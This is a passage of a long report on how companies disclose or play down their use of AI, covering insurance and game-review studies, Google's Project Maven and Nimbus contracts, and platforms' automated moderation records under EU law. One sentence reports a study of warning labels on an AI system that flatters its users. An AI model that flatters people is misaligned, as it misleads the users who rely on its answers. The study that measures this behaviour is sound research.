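These percentages are imprecise because each group had only about 100 people. Chance alone could put the attitude threshold anywhere from about 47% to 95%. The range for renewals extends past 100%, and a threshold that high would mean that a company gains from lying even when exposure is certain.

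The calculation also rests on assumptions that could be wrong. The participants behind the 3.39 had confirmation that the insurer used no AI, whereas customers of a company that lies undetected have only its word, so the true figure may be lower, which would lower the threshold too. The calculation treats every point on the scale as equally valuable to the company, and it assumes that exposure damages only the goodwill of the customer who finds out, although a newspaper story would reach many others. And since every participant in the experiment got bad news from the insurer, they may have blamed the AI for it. Satisfied customers might mind the AI less, which would shrink the gain from hiding it.

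The calculation also leaves out legal costs, which could change the result. If fines and lawsuits after exposure hurt the insurer as much as a further one-point drop in customers' attitude, the threshold would fall from 71% to about 40%. But the experiment covers only people who have already bought a policy, so it leaves out those who would see "we use AI" on the website and go elsewhere. The more such customers there are, the more reason the insurer has to deny using AI.

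Despite this uncertainty, the pattern weakens the hope that fear of exposure will keep companies honest. Most of the damage comes from using AI, and lying about it adds comparatively little.

### Game reviews and archived pages

Steam has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024, so researchers can see how players treat labelled games. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* compares 166,745 reviews of these games with 341,447 reviews of games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which algorithms build levels or worlds. Reviewers recommended the AI-labelled games 68.4% of the time and the others 86.3% of the time.

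Much of that gap may have nothing to do with attitudes to AI. The labelled games are cheaper and more often free, and a team that saves money on artwork may also save on testing. The gap remained after adjustments for whether a game was free, whether it was finished and how long the reviewer had played, but there was no independent measure of quality to adjust for.

Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI-labelled games mention AI, and 49.5% of those recommend the game. Leaving them out would raise the overall recommendation rate for these games only from 68.4% to about 69.3%, so players who openly object to AI account for about one of the 17.9 points. Other players who didn't recommend these games may have disliked something that AI caused without knowing the cause, or simply disliked the game.

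*Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) compared how often words such as "AI", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy" appeared in negative reviews of games with and without an AI disclosure label. The rate was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones, but the margin of error on the difference includes zero. The unlabelled group had only 19 games. Players also called games lazy long before generative AI, so that word may not be a reaction to AI use.

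Labelled games look much better in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026). The median labelled game in a subsample they checked had 85.9% positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. A median counts every game equally, while the 68.4% figure counts every review equally, so a few popular but disliked games could explain much of the difference. Madanamootoo co-founded an AI platform for game developers, as the paper acknowledges.

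These studies can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the games, but the reviews show how players respond when they think a developer has misled them. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* includes a close reading of about 600 reviews that mention AI. The sample favours negative reviews by design, so it can't show how common each complaint is. Some players enjoyed a game but still voted against it to protest against AI art.

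Other players checked what developers said about their use of AI. When one developer claimed to have been open about AI all along, a player used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to show that this was untrue. Another developer admitted using AI only for "creative references and sources of inspiration", and a player pointed out that characters in the game had hands with three fingers. Partial disclosure can therefore lead to the exposure penalty too. But the player caught the second developer because the AI had made a visible mistake, and such mistakes become rarer as image generators improve.

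Buyers also suspect AI where there is no label. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, used language models to score 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers for suspicion that AI had written the book. About 4% of the reviews expressed it. The share was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of only 37 reviews) and nearly 6% for gardening books. Dibia didn't establish which books AI had written. Some of these reviewers may have accused people who wrote every word themselves, in which case buyers are penalizing honest authors too.

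Suspicion of AI use doesn't necessarily stop sales. Dibia cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction that found books with a lot of detected AI text reaching the top sales ranks without any disclosure. AI detectors make mistakes, but the result suggests that many readers either don't notice undisclosed AI or don't mind it.

### A market where disclosure changed nothing

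The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a study that built a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent. An AI designed other games on its own, and the same agent coded them. Buyers tried each game and then stated the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of a plainer version. They spent real money, under rules that made an honest answer their best strategy.

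Buyers preferred the AI's games. In the first study, they offered 47 cents on average for a game the AI designed alone and 37 cents for one a person designed. The AI's games also beat those of people who worked in creative industries.

Conlon and Schwardmann told only some buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game. Across the studies, buyers who didn't know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The informed buyers later recalled the designer correctly for 93% of the games, so they hadn't overlooked the information. The uninformed buyers couldn't tell the AI's games from the human ones. They thought a person had probably designed the game about as often for both.

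This is better evidence than a trust rating because buyers had to pay for what they said they wanted. But the result implies a margin of error of about 6 cents in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a modest penalty. It would very probably have detected a loss on the scale of Kickstarter's, which would have been about 19 cents on a 47-cent game.

Every game in the market involved AI, because the human designers used it to write their code. Buyers learned from the disclosure whether a person had contributed the ideas, not whether the developer had used AI. The experiment therefore can't show how buyers would treat a game made without any AI.

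Buyers had also played each game before they made an offer, so they had less need to guess at its quality than Kickstarter backers, who pay for something they can't try and may never receive. Backers have to guess from what they know of the creator, and learning that AI did the work could reasonably change that guess.

### Which products and buyers show a penalty

The penalty should therefore be larger for things that buyers can't judge before paying, or sometimes even afterwards. Health insurance customers, for example, find out what a policy is worth only when they fall ill, and even then they can't easily tell whether the insurer calculated their cover fairly.

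Buyers' reactions also seem to depend on what the AI is doing. Before Kickstarter's rule, projects that mentioned AI raised more than others, perhaps because many of them offered AI as a feature. In the disclosure section, Kickstarter then asked creators about a different use: how much of their own work they had handed over to AI. Steam reviewers made a similar distinction. Some praised games that let players talk to AI characters, or whose developers had used AI to sharpen old artwork, but they disliked AI as a cheap replacement for artists. A few complained that a developer had not used AI to fix a bad translation.

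The gap on Steam was 27.5 points for action games but only 1.6 for simulations. Nobody has explained this difference convincingly, and it may have more to do with which developers use AI in each genre than with what players want.

Labeling a product as AI has little effect when buyers already know that it is. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels with 2,610 participants on an AI system that flatters its users. A label that only identified the system as AI did not significantly change how participants saw it, while labels that warned of flattery slightly lowered their trust. A chatbot company has more to lose by disclosing its chatbot's flaws than by disclosing that it is AI.

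Disclosure can even help. Wang and Liang cite research in which it made people more willing to engage with short videos, particularly when they thought the AI was capable. They also cite a study in which listeners trusted cloned voices more than other voice agents, and kept trusting them after learning that AI was involved.

Buyers also differ in how much trust they lose. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, the loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Ober reports that it also showed up among people who used AI often. Familiarity alone may therefore not prevent the loss of trust, although Schilke and Reimann say in a University of Arizona article that they don't know whether it will fade as AI becomes more common.

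Surveys suggest that many people dislike the word "AI". In a June 2026 poll for the web-publishing company WordPress VIP, 60% of American adults said that the word put them off in brands' messages, according to *Ludzie mają dość. Nowe badanie to lektura obowiązkowa producentów elektroniki* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. This result concerns advertising, and people who are tired of hearing about AI may still buy the product. But companies read such polls, and one that takes this result at face value will see a reason to drop the word, even if its own customers would not have paid less.

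## How has AI been kept out of view in defence contracts?

In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, emailed a colleague in defence sales about how to publicise a new Pentagon contract. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," Li wrote, according to a New York Times report quoted by Business Insider. She said weaponised AI was among the most sensitive topics in the field and would be "red meat to the media".

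The email is strong evidence of strategic intent. The contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to analyse drone video. Other leaked emails about the contract let readers compare what Google knew with what it told people.

### What was secret about Project Maven

The programme itself was public. The Pentagon announced it in April 2017, because its drones recorded more footage than analysts could watch and it wanted software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Conger and Cameron report in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the Pentagon said the software would recognise up to 38 categories of object. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the programme, told an industry conference that summer that it needed commercial partners. He mentioned that Google's Eric Schmidt was now calling Google an AI company, but did not name Google as a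 partner.

The public didn't know that Google won part of the work that September, or how much more it hoped to earn. Google had no direct contract with the Pentagon. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) revealed that the company worked through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who studies defence subcontracts, told Stewart (2020), in *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar*, that federal procurement records for the work don't mention Google.

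Poulson thinks the obscurity is deliberate. It may be, but using an intermediary is weak evidence of intent by itself because subcontracting is common. Poulson counted more than 5,000 military and law-enforcement subcontracts for Microsoft alone, and Amazon also used ECS for a military cloud contract.

The publicity terms are harder to explain as routine. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, told colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. The Pentagon "will not say anything about Google without our approval", Black wrote, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Google's approval would not have been enough to release its name if the name had been a military secret, so the veto protected Google at least as much as it protected the Pentagon.

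Black nevertheless argued for an announcement. Black warned that Google's role "will eventually get out", partly because outsiders could request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" Black also thought the attention might benefit Google. But the disagreement was more about timing and control than about openness. The Intercept (2019) reported that Black also wrote that month of the "need to keep Google under the radar".

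Black was right that the secret wouldn't last, but it didn't come out through a records request. When The Intercept requested the records, the Pentagon found 5,000 relevant pages and withheld them all. The news came from inside Google, where information about the project spread on an internal mailing list and outraged some employees. About a week later, on 6 March 2018, Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's story. Companies that hide AI work from their own staff are hiding it from the people most likely to come across it.

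### What Google said after the story broke

Google could no longer follow Li's advice, and its spokesperson openly mentioned machine learning, but the company made its contribution sound small and harmless. It said it was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs", access to its free machine learning toolkit, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. It also said the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

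The Pentagon's Maven programme was well publicised, but Google's part in it was not until Gizmodo's story. A month after that story, when more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter against the work, a Google spokesperson called Maven "a well-publicized DoD project", according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018).

The claim about open-source software was also true but incomplete. Anyone can download TensorFlow, but that does not mean anyone can download a model that engineers build with it for one customer. Internal emails show that Google and its partners worked extensively on algorithms for the Pentagon and wanted to create a system that could watch entire cities, according to a Gizmodo report carried by TOLOnews. Quartz, citing the same emails, describes a tool like Google Earth that would let a user click on a building and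 see everything associated with it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, who published a history of Maven in 2026, says Cukor wanted Google to supply both the detection algorithms and "a kind of Google Earth for war".

"Non-offensive" is more defensible, because the software labelled objects while people decided what to do about them. The term still leaves out what the customer did next. Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, also insisted that it was "not a weapons project" (Breaking Defense, *Google To Pentagon*, 2019). But the Pentagon had already announced in 2017 that analysts were using Maven for drone strikes against Islamic State. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Google's own algorithms later supported Maven's work in Afghanistan.

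Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, also told Google's staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in the email, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million. Black expected spending to grow to $250 million a year.

The Intercept treats the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, although Black's sentence could also refer to the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. In that case, Google would have earned $125 million to $150 million a year if it had kept its initial share of 50–60%. Google declined to discuss the emails, and the $9 million may have an accounting explanation. But employees were asking what kind of business Google was entering, and the figure Greene gave them covered only a pilot project.

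About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract, though work would continue until March 2019. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI. According to Kraus, the Pentagon kept using the Maven algorithms after the contract ended, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.

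### Who could not judge the work

Google's engineers had the most immediate use for the information. Some did not want to work for a military supplier, as the resignations showed, but most of the engineers had no chance to object for about five months.

The public had to judge Maven without knowing who was building it, and learned little more after the story broke. In a memo defending the refusal to release any of the 5,000 pages, a Pentagon official argued that disclosing information about Maven could endanger lives. The Pentagon withheld the pages as "critical infrastructure security information", a legal category that mostly concerns things like pipelines and explosives. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that the Pentagon had nothing it could release.

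Some legislators may have known about Google's involvement, because members of the committees that fund the Pentagon can ask for classified briefings. Anyone in Congress who relied on public procurement records would not have found out.

Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS. An official cited procurement rules that exempt some national security contracts and some agencies, but would not say which exemption applied. Gonzalez cites an estimate that US military and intelligence agencies awarded Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company at least $28 billion between 2018 and 2022, but thinks the total is probably much higher because so many large contracts are classified.

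The White House budget office requires civilian agencies to publish an inventory of their AI systems every year, but its 2024 guidance exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and so did the 2025 guidance that replaced it. This secrecy is the government's rather than the suppliers', but suppliers benefit because any AI they understate is less likely to be exposed.

Public attention to the companies involved is also uneven. Microsoft was the largest subcontractor on ECS's Maven awards, according to The American Prospect, but the protests made Maven famous as a Google project.

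### Project Nimbus and the word "cloud"

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract was public from the start. Google has repeatedly said that the work is "not directed at" classified or highly sensitive tasks, or at military tasks involving weapons or intelligence.

The phrase "not directed at" is strategically vague because it describes Google's intent without ruling out any use. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that the contract documents allow the government to "make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogue. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries an earlier report that Israel required its leading arms makers to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. When a reporter asked how that fitted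 with the claim that Nimbus did not involve weapons, a Google spokesperson repeated the claim.

Google was franker in its internal reports. *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (The Intercept, 2025) reports that, before bidding, Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software and knew it could not restrict what the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency moved to the cloud. Both agencies would use Nimbus for unclassified work, and a second contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified work. Google could therefore truthfully say that Nimbus was not for classified work and still give listeners the wrong impression of what Israel's security agencies were buying. Google did not answer questions about its involvement in Natrolite.

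Google also said that Israeli ministries had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. According to the government's overview of the contract, only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies. Israel's finance ministry keeps that version confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much it differs from the usual terms. Google's claim about the acceptable use policy seems accurate, but an internal report treated the policy mainly as a way to block things like sexual images and computer viruses. Where Google's terms conflict with the government's requirements, the interpretation that most favours the customer prevails.

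The word "cloud" also hides the AI. Many people take it to mean storage, but by 2022 Google had made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the Ministry of Defense. Google knew that the difference between storage and AI mattered, because Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy it hired to vet the deal, had advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military.

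The evidence of motive is weaker for Nimbus than for Maven. Google's internal reports warn of "reputation harm", but nobody has published an email telling staff to describe Nimbus as a cloud contract to avoid that harm. Google's clearest understatements concerned the contract's military reach and the company's own lack of control.

Google gave its staff the same account in October 2024, when Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, assured them that the company's usual policies covered Nimbus. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who worked on using AI to save electricity, felt hypocritical when colleagues discussed such good causes without "even mentioning Project Nimbus", according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

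### What Microsoft could have known

Microsoft said in May 2025 that internal and external reviews had found no evidence so far that the Israeli military had used its AI or its Azure cloud to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged supplying both to Israel's Ministry of Defense, but said it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

That August The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it cut off some storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. It had reviewed its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages,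 without reading the customer's data.

The May statement may still have been honest, because Microsoft had been looking for evidence of harm in Gaza and the August report was largely about surveillance. But suppliers keep such business records anyway, so being unable to read a customer's files is a weaker excuse than it sounds. The May statement also covered only the question Microsoft had chosen to investigate, and a hurried reader could take "no evidence" of one use as reassurance about all of them.

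### The 2026 agreements

By 2026 the Pentagon was naming its AI suppliers itself. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The dispute is now about what the agreements allow.

Fortune (2026) reports that Google followed OpenAI and xAI in allowing the military to use its models for "any lawful purpose". According to Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), however, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that Google's deal covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Which description is more accurate depends on whether those exclusions bind the Pentagon or only record what the two sides expect, and outsiders cannot check because the detailed terms are unpublished.

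Even binding exclusions would still allow many uses. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans doesn't protect anyone else, and a weapon isn't fully autonomous if a person approves each target, however quickly. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition of autonomy. A company can therefore promise that people remain in control without saying how much control they have.

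Google also has less to fear from its staff than it did in 2018. Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the new deal, according to Fortune, but management went ahead with it. Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts, Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). If a company no longer loses contracts because of protests, it has less reason to hide that it sells AI to the military, though it may still prefer to be vague about how the AI is used.

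### Secrecy, ignorance or reputation?

Armed forces have good reasons to hide how their systems work, and suppliers often don't know what customers do with general-purpose software. Companies may therefore say nothing publicly about AI in defence contracts for either of these reasons, as well as to avoid bad press. The documents below could help to distinguish between these explanations.

| Innocent explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
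|---|---|---|
| The information was classified | A security ruling, made before the contract, that covers the withheld fact | A clause that lets the supplier approve its release |
| Disclosure would endanger operations | A military request to withhold specific details | Emails in which the supplier asks for silence to protect its image |
| The supplier didn't know about the use | Billing and support records with no sign of it | Visits to users, custom engineering or an internal risk report |

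Enough of these documents have leaked about Maven to rule out ignorance as an explanation. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use its technology. Operational security may explain why the Pentagon withheld technical details, but it doesn't explain Li's email or Google's power to approve publicity. Shanahan later said that the government had been willing to talk but Google had been reluctant to discuss its role. His account matches the emails, although he had the Pentagon's reputation to defend and its spokesperson had refused to name any contractor when Gizmodo asked.

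The customer's insistence on confidentiality explains why Google can't publish the adjusted terms for Nimbus, but not why it keeps referring people to its standard terms. The draft contracts and the instructions to Google's press office would reveal more than another public statement. The full text of the clauses on permitted uses would settle most of the dispute over the 2026 agreements.

Other defence suppliers show that a company can keep operations secret while still talking about its AI. The American Prospect describes Amazon and two AI companies, Clarifai and Rebellion Defense, as relatively open about their defence work. Palantir, which built Maven's main software platform after Google left, is much more vocal. Its chief executive boasted in 2024 that the project had "really changed the history of the world". Manson told Hendrix that even Palantir's supporters in the Pentagon had asked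 it to draw less attention to itself, because Maven was supposed to be a Pentagon project.

Palantir and Google worked for the same programme but had to please different audiences, and the two-audience model would predict that this difference matters. Palantir's military customers and investors wanted to hear about AI in warfare, while Google also had to keep thousands of engineers who did not want to hear about it.

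## How do online platforms describe automated content moderation?

When a video disappears from Google's YouTube, its creator wants to know whether a person or a machine removed it. Large platforms answer that question in help pages, replies to complaints and records that European law requires them to publish. These answers often conflict, even within one company.

### How a platform moderates a post

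First, software flags a post or somebody reports it. Then software or a person decides what to do, such as delete the post, show it to fewer people or close the account. If the user appeals, software or a person decides again.

YouTube says on a help page that its software uses machine learning and is trained on human reviewers' past decisions. The software may act by itself when it is highly confident that a video breaks the rules, but in "the majority of cases", YouTube says, it only passes the video to a trained reviewer. According to YouTube's enforcement FAQ, people also check videos that users report, and the company promises that a person will look at every appeal.

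People can take part in automated moderation in at least four ways. They can review a post before the platform removes it, review the appeal, label the examples that train the system, or check a sample of its decisions afterwards. "Our moderators review content" is true in all four cases, but only the first requires a person to look at the post before it is removed. Suppose a system deletes 1,000 posts and 50 users appeal. If a person reads all 50 appeals, the platform can truthfully say that humans review every appeal, although nobody has looked at the other 950 posts.

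Even when a person makes every moderation decision, they see only the posts that the software selected, and they may also see its recommendation. They may add very little judgment of their own, like a loan officer who spends four seconds on each application.

### The two records that EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to produce a statement of reasons whenever it removes or restricts something. The statement records what the platform did and why, so that the user can understand and challenge the decision. Since September 2023, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU have also had to send these statements to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs and anyone can search.

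Two fields in the database cover automation. One records whether the platform detected the post by automated means (yes or no), and the other records whether the decision was not automated, partially automated or fully automated. If a user reports a post and a model deletes it without human help, the correct entries are "no" and "fully automated". Outsiders can't check the entries against the post, because the database holds only information about the decision.

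Platforms must also publish periodic transparency reports, which give totals for the same activity, how much of it they automate, and how accurate the automation is. At first each company chose its own format. The Commission imposed common templates from 1 July 2025, so the first reports to use them cover the second half of that year.

### What X and Meta recorded in 2023

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own reports. X submitted 466,400 statements and marked every one as manual, for both detection and decision. But in its transparency report, which covered 54 days of roughly the same period, X said that machine learning models flagged content and sometimes acted on it. It reported automating 36.5%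 of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of its 2 million actions on accounts, or about 1.5 million actions in all.

The contradiction is less direct than it looks, because X's statements all cited illegal content, while 95% of the account actions in its report concerned spam and manipulation. Most of the 1.5 million automated actions may never have entered the database, in which case X left them out instead of mislabelling them. The labels it did submit are still hard to believe, because they would mean that people dealt with every item on the day it was posted, without any automated help. X also classed 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images.

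The mismatch between reports and database entries was clearer for Meta's two platforms. Facebook reported removing 46.7 million pieces of content automatically, 94% of the total, and Instagram reported 75.1 million, or 98%. In the database, however, neither platform recorded any decisions as fully automated, and both labeled nearly all of them "partially automated".

Meta said in its reports that people check the accuracy of its automated systems, which may be why it chose "partially". Trujillo and colleagues reject that reading because no person takes part when the system removes a particular post. They are probably right, since each statement describes one decision, and the people who check the system's general accuracy take no part in that decision.

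The early errors could also make a platform look more automated. TikTok reported that it had removed 45% of non-advertising content automatically in September 2023, but the figure in the database was 95%.

### The first harmonised reports

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that the problems remained a year after the database opened. The study covered 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found no meaningful change in moderation around the European elections in June. It couldn't determine whether the platforms had changed nothing or had made changes that the database didn't show.

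Common templates should have made the comparison easier. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first harmonised reports with 630.27 million statements that the same eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their own rules. These actions make up the vast majority of moderation, and the reports and statements should give the same count of them.

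| | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) | Automated share in the report, compared with the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | Similar |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | Further apart than Facebook's |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | Much higher |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | Much higher |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | Similar |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | Similar |
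| X | None | 20.87 | No comparison possible |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | Much higher |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | Much higher |

The last column favors the platforms because Trujillo and colleagues counted partially automated decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook's two records match only when decisions are counted this way. In the database itself, Facebook and Instagram still hadn't classed any decisions as fully automated.

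X still marked nearly all its statements as manual and dated almost all the decisions to the day the content appeared. It submitted about 220,000 statements, all about illegal content, and none for the 20.87 million actions it reported taking under its own rules. An outsider relying on the database would therefore miss almost all of X's moderation, automated or not.

Pinterest recorded 99% of its decisions as partially automated and said it had detected the posts without automation, but its report said that automation alone handled a very high share. This was the widest gap of all. The comparison counted partial automation as full automation, so it is odd that such a large gap remained. The most likely explanation is that the comparison also took account of how Pinterest said it had detected the posts.

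YouTube's advertisements are the cleanest case. The two counts differ by less than 2%, so both records presumably cover the same actions, yet they disagree badly about how many were automated. The study measures the disagreement with Cohen's *h*, a standard way to compare two proportions:

*h* = |2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂|

The effect size *h* is 0 when two proportions are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other is 100%. For YouTube's advertisements, *h* was 1.5, the same as it would be for proportions of 90% and 23%. Missing statements can't explain a difference that large when the totals nearly match.

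TikTok, by contrast, marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, and its report gave a similar share. It did not play down its automation, though its reporting had failings, including 36 days with no submissions and a typical delay of over two weeks. TikTok had about 178 million monthly users in the EU at the time, so a platform can evidently disclose near-total automation and keep a very large audience.

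### Bad forms or bad faith?

The database is partly to blame. Its original form had no option for actions against accounts, so Facebook and Instagram filed most of their statements under "other". It is also unclear how much human involvement makes a decision "partially" automated, and the 2026 study recommends that the Commission properly define the term.

The form doesn't make clear what counts as one decision either. On each of three days in December 2023, YouTube recorded more than 1.25 million actions, most of them as detected automatically and decided by a human. That seems like too many for people to have decided one by one. If an employee bans an advertiser with 10,000 advertisements, the platform might record 10,000 human decisions, but nobody outside YouTube can tell whether something like that happened.

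Other errors look like confusion. In 2023 Snapchat recorded hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", a status that no EU country had yet given to anyone, apparently because it ran its own programme with the same name. In late 2025 it recorded in the database 1.76 million actions prompted by notices of illegal content but only 2,961 in its report, a discrepancy with no obvious benefit to Snapchat.

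X also seems unlikely to be hiding its automation, since it describes that automation in detail in its public transparency report. Trujillo and colleagues gave the report 4.67 out of 5, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest score, but gave X's database entries 1, the lowest of the eight platforms. They suspect that separate teams produce the report and the entries.

These excuses are weaker now than in 2023, when platforms had only a few months to adapt to a new form. By late 2025 researchers had published the mismatches at X and Meta, and neither company had fixed its labels. The companies seem to have chosen not to, perhaps only to avoid spending money on a form that brought few penalties.

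The companies' own reports show that they knew about the automation. But nothing published so far shows that they expected to gain from the wrong labels, and nobody has leaked an instruction to use them. The database is therefore strong evidence that the companies' reporting was inaccurate, but only weak evidence that the inaccuracy was strategic.

### YouTube's "No GenAI" reply

The wording of YouTube's statements about Shorts, its short videos, is better evidence of strategy, although that dispute was about edits rather than removals. As early as June 2025, viewers noticed that faces and hair in some Shorts looked unnaturally clean. In August, the musician Rhett Shull, who has about 750,000 subscribers, showed that YouTube had altered his clips and those of several larger channels. YouTube had not told the creators or their viewers. Shull feared his audience would think he was using AI.

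On 20 August, Rene Ritchie, YouTube's liaison to creators, responded in a post reproduced in GB News' *YouTube is using AI to edit videos without telling anyone*. The post began "No GenAI, no upscaling" and said YouTube was using "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise, much as a smartphone does while recording. Six days later, Ritchie promised creators a way to opt out.

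YouTube's distinction has some merit. People had accused the company of putting generated material into their videos, and its denial addressed their main worry. Cleaning up a blurred face is different from inventing one, and Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, points out that magazines have airbrushed photographs for decades. The post also named the technology. Woolley's objection that machine learning is a kind of AI corrects something YouTube implied but did not state. YouTube's own help page on moderation calls machine learning "a type of artificial intelligence".

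But many people took the reply as a denial that YouTube had used AI at all. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* summed up the company's position as "But swears it's not AI". If a technology magazine understood it that way, ordinary viewers probably did too. TechRadar also found the smartphone comparison flawed, because a phone alters the picture before its owner sees it, whereas YouTube altered videos that their creators had already approved and uploaded.

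Ritchie later explained that "GenAI" usually means technologies such as transformers and large language models. That is a strange way to judge whether a video filter counts as GenAI, because the generative models most similar to such filters are diffusion models.

YouTube does use the term "AI" elsewhere. A page for creators describes its "AI-powered Content Moderation". On 29 October 2025, YouTube announced a tool that raises the resolution of old videos (Bloomberg Law, *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos*, 2025). In *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, YouTube called this an "AI-powered feature" and promised clear labels and an opt-out. *Video & audio quality enhancements*, the YouTube help page that tells creators how to switch such changes off, says that the same tool uses "Google-built technology" and doesn't mention AI.

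YouTube mentioned AI when it was promoting the tool and left it out when it was explaining how to refuse it. Help pages often leave out technical detail, and different people probably wrote the two descriptions. But the August reply was to creators who were specifically worried about AI, and YouTube chose words that made the technology sound old and familiar, probably to calm them.

### Did AI cause the disputed removals?

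Late in 2025, YouTube removed two tutorials on bypassing restrictions in Windows 11, saying they could lead to physical harm. Their creator first suspected that an overzealous AI system was responsible. YouTube restored both videos and said that its "initial actions" were not the result of automation. It's FOSS points out in *YouTube Goes Bonkers, Removes Windows 11 Bypass Tutorials* that this phrase could refer to the removals, the rejected appeals or both.

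It's FOSS also asks how a human could see a risk of death in a Windows tutorial. A hurried reviewer could make that mistake, particularly if a model had already flagged the video as dangerous and the reviewer only had to confirm it. YouTube's denial could then be accurate about the decision but leave out how the video reached the reviewer. The company could have clarified this by saying who or what acted at each stage.

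A larger dispute followed in November, when many creators lost whole channels. YouTube closed the creator Enderman's channel after wrongly linking it to a Japanese channel that had broken the rules, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). YouTube said that people reviewed appeals, but creators reported refusals within minutes, some in under a minute. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* adds that YouTube told some creators it had provisionally reinstated their channels, then removed the channels again hours later.

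In its response on 13 November, YouTube said it had re-examined hundreds of cases raised on social media, upheld the vast majority and found no bugs, as PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports. It acknowledged that both automation and people find and close related channels, and said that anyone who appeals again after a refusal gets an automatic email.

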